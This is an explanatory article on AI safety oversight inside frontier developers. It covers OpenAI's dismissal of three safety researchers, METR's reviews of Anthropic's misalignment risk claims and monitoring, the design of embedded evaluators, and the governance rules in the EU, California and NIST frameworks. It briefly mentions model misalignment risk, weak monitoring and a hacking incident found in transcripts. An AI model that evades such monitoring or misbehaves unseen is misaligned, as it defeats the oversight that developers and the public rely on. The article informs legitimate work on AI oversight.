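On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of the first coverage.

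OpenAI says the three broke clear policies. In its first statement, it said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him more detail.

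Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also expresses a fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety.

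The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against people whose message it dislikes.

A DPO's legal rights might not have helped Korbak, because they cover contact with a public authority, and METR is a private organisation that OpenAI had invited on its own terms. A DPO who gave trade secrets to a private body could also breach the duty of confidentiality. The rights would probably have protected someone who took the same information to a regulator.

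The case may affect employees who had no part in it. They cannot tell from OpenAI's explanation which messages to an evaluator are safe to send, so cautious employees will send fewer. The DPO doesn't face this uncertainty because the GDPR names the authority in advance as somebody the officer may talk to.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider's findings depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

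The three outside reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were able to publish this conclusion, which ordinary readers could not have reached themselves.

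But Jurkovic and colleagues worked from that report alone. If Anthropic's researchers had dropped difficult tests before writing it, the reviewers could not have known. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and none altered its conclusions.

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

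METR concluded in its assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

When METR gained more access, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. An earlier pilot involved fewer such redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

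A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the November redactions. In a letter of December 4, Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A data protection authority need not accept such a refusal, because it can order an organisation to hand over information.

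Preparing material for an outsider can help a company find problems it had missed. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth hacking incident while assembling material for METR. Its own first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed them. An internal officer with the right to demand records might have prompted the same discovery.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

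Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It said evaluators needed expertise and should hold no shares in the company they examine.

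Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that, under the new terms, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It has given up its veto over publication and may redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The November assessment began in August, before this announcement, and allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public.

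In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics complain in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme OpenAI announced on November 16 was narrower. Staff from four organisations became "embedded assessors", each working on particular aspects of safety. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

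Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had hidden a bad test result would therefore have little privacy. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. New programmes often start narrowly, but OpenAI announced this one six weeks after the dismissals, when employees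 had particular reason to want a clear, private way to speak.

Gyges (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that a professional auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

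The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The staffing objection also has some force, given how many transcripts Anthropic alone produces. The objection about closeness is weaker. METR has worked with five large AI companies and also assists public bodies, including the European AI Office, and it has repeatedly contradicted Anthropic's more reassuring claims in its reviews.

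A private evaluator such as METR can publish criticism that an employee might not dare to write, but it has access only as long as the developer allows it. A DPO rarely speaks in public but has a legal right to stay in the role and to contact the regulator.

### What current rules require inside a developer

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to appoint anybody like a DPO. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but they can decide who does this work.

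The Act does create one contact point. A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This duty to report is stronger than a DPO's, but the representative may be a law firm that never sees the model. EU whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches of the Act.

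The code of practice for general-purpose models is much more specific. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter assigns responsibilities much as the three lines model does.

- **Ownership.** Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, are responsible for managing it.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person may not also run research or product development.
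- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- **Assurance.** Somebody such as a head of internal audit checks whether the arrangements work.

The code thus accepts the argument that researchers should own the risk, and adds a conflict-of-interest rule for the person who monitors them. OpenAI's Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, could be an owner under the code but not the monitor. The same would be true of a chief science officer who served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The code also expects companies to give these people adequate money, staff and computing power. It lists non-retaliation against employees who inform the authorities as a sign of a healthy culture, but does not give the monitor a DPO's protection against dismissal.

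The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework advises organisations to document who is responsible for AI risks and to make senior executives responsible for decisions about them. It also recommends that assessments involve people who did not build the system. The framework is voluntary and creates no legal protection for an employee who objects.

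California's SB 53, which is binding, requires large developers to describe their internal governance in the frameworks they publish, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. It does not require them to put any particular function in charge of AI risk. Its rules on employees are much more detailed. A developer may not punish staff who work on safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

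An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so a message to it would not qualify for this protection, even if the same message to the attorney general would.

Proposals made in California in November 2026 would put monitors inside AI laboratories. If a statute created these positions, a developer could not end the monitors' access at will, which would answer one of Gyges's objections to METR. The proposals are not yet law, so they do not assign ownership of AI risk or protect any employee.

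*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the newest commitments, made in December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates for carrying out an accord they had signed with the White House in September. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

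| Rule | Names an owner | Protects staff | Gives staff an outside line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | No | Yes, through whistleblower law | Yes, to public authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, executives who run the risky activity | In part, as a sign of a healthy culture | In part, by discouraging retaliation for informing authorities |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | In general terms, senior executives | No | No |
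| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, if they work on safety risks | Yes, to the attorney general or a federal authority |
| December 2026 agreement (voluntary) | No, only a monitoring team | No | No |

The December agreement would give all six companies an internal monitor and an external auditor, which is more than most of them had promised in their published safety policies when Stelling and colleagues scored those policies. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments covers whether the monitoring team can delay a release or whom it reports to.

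They also do not cover employees who want to speak to the auditor. Suppose a researcher learns in February 2027 that a colleague gave the auditor an incomplete test record. If the danger was serious enough, the researcher could tell the attorney general with some legal protection. Telling the auditor would be quicker and probably more useful, but it would carry much the same risk that Korbak faced in talking to METR, if his account is right.
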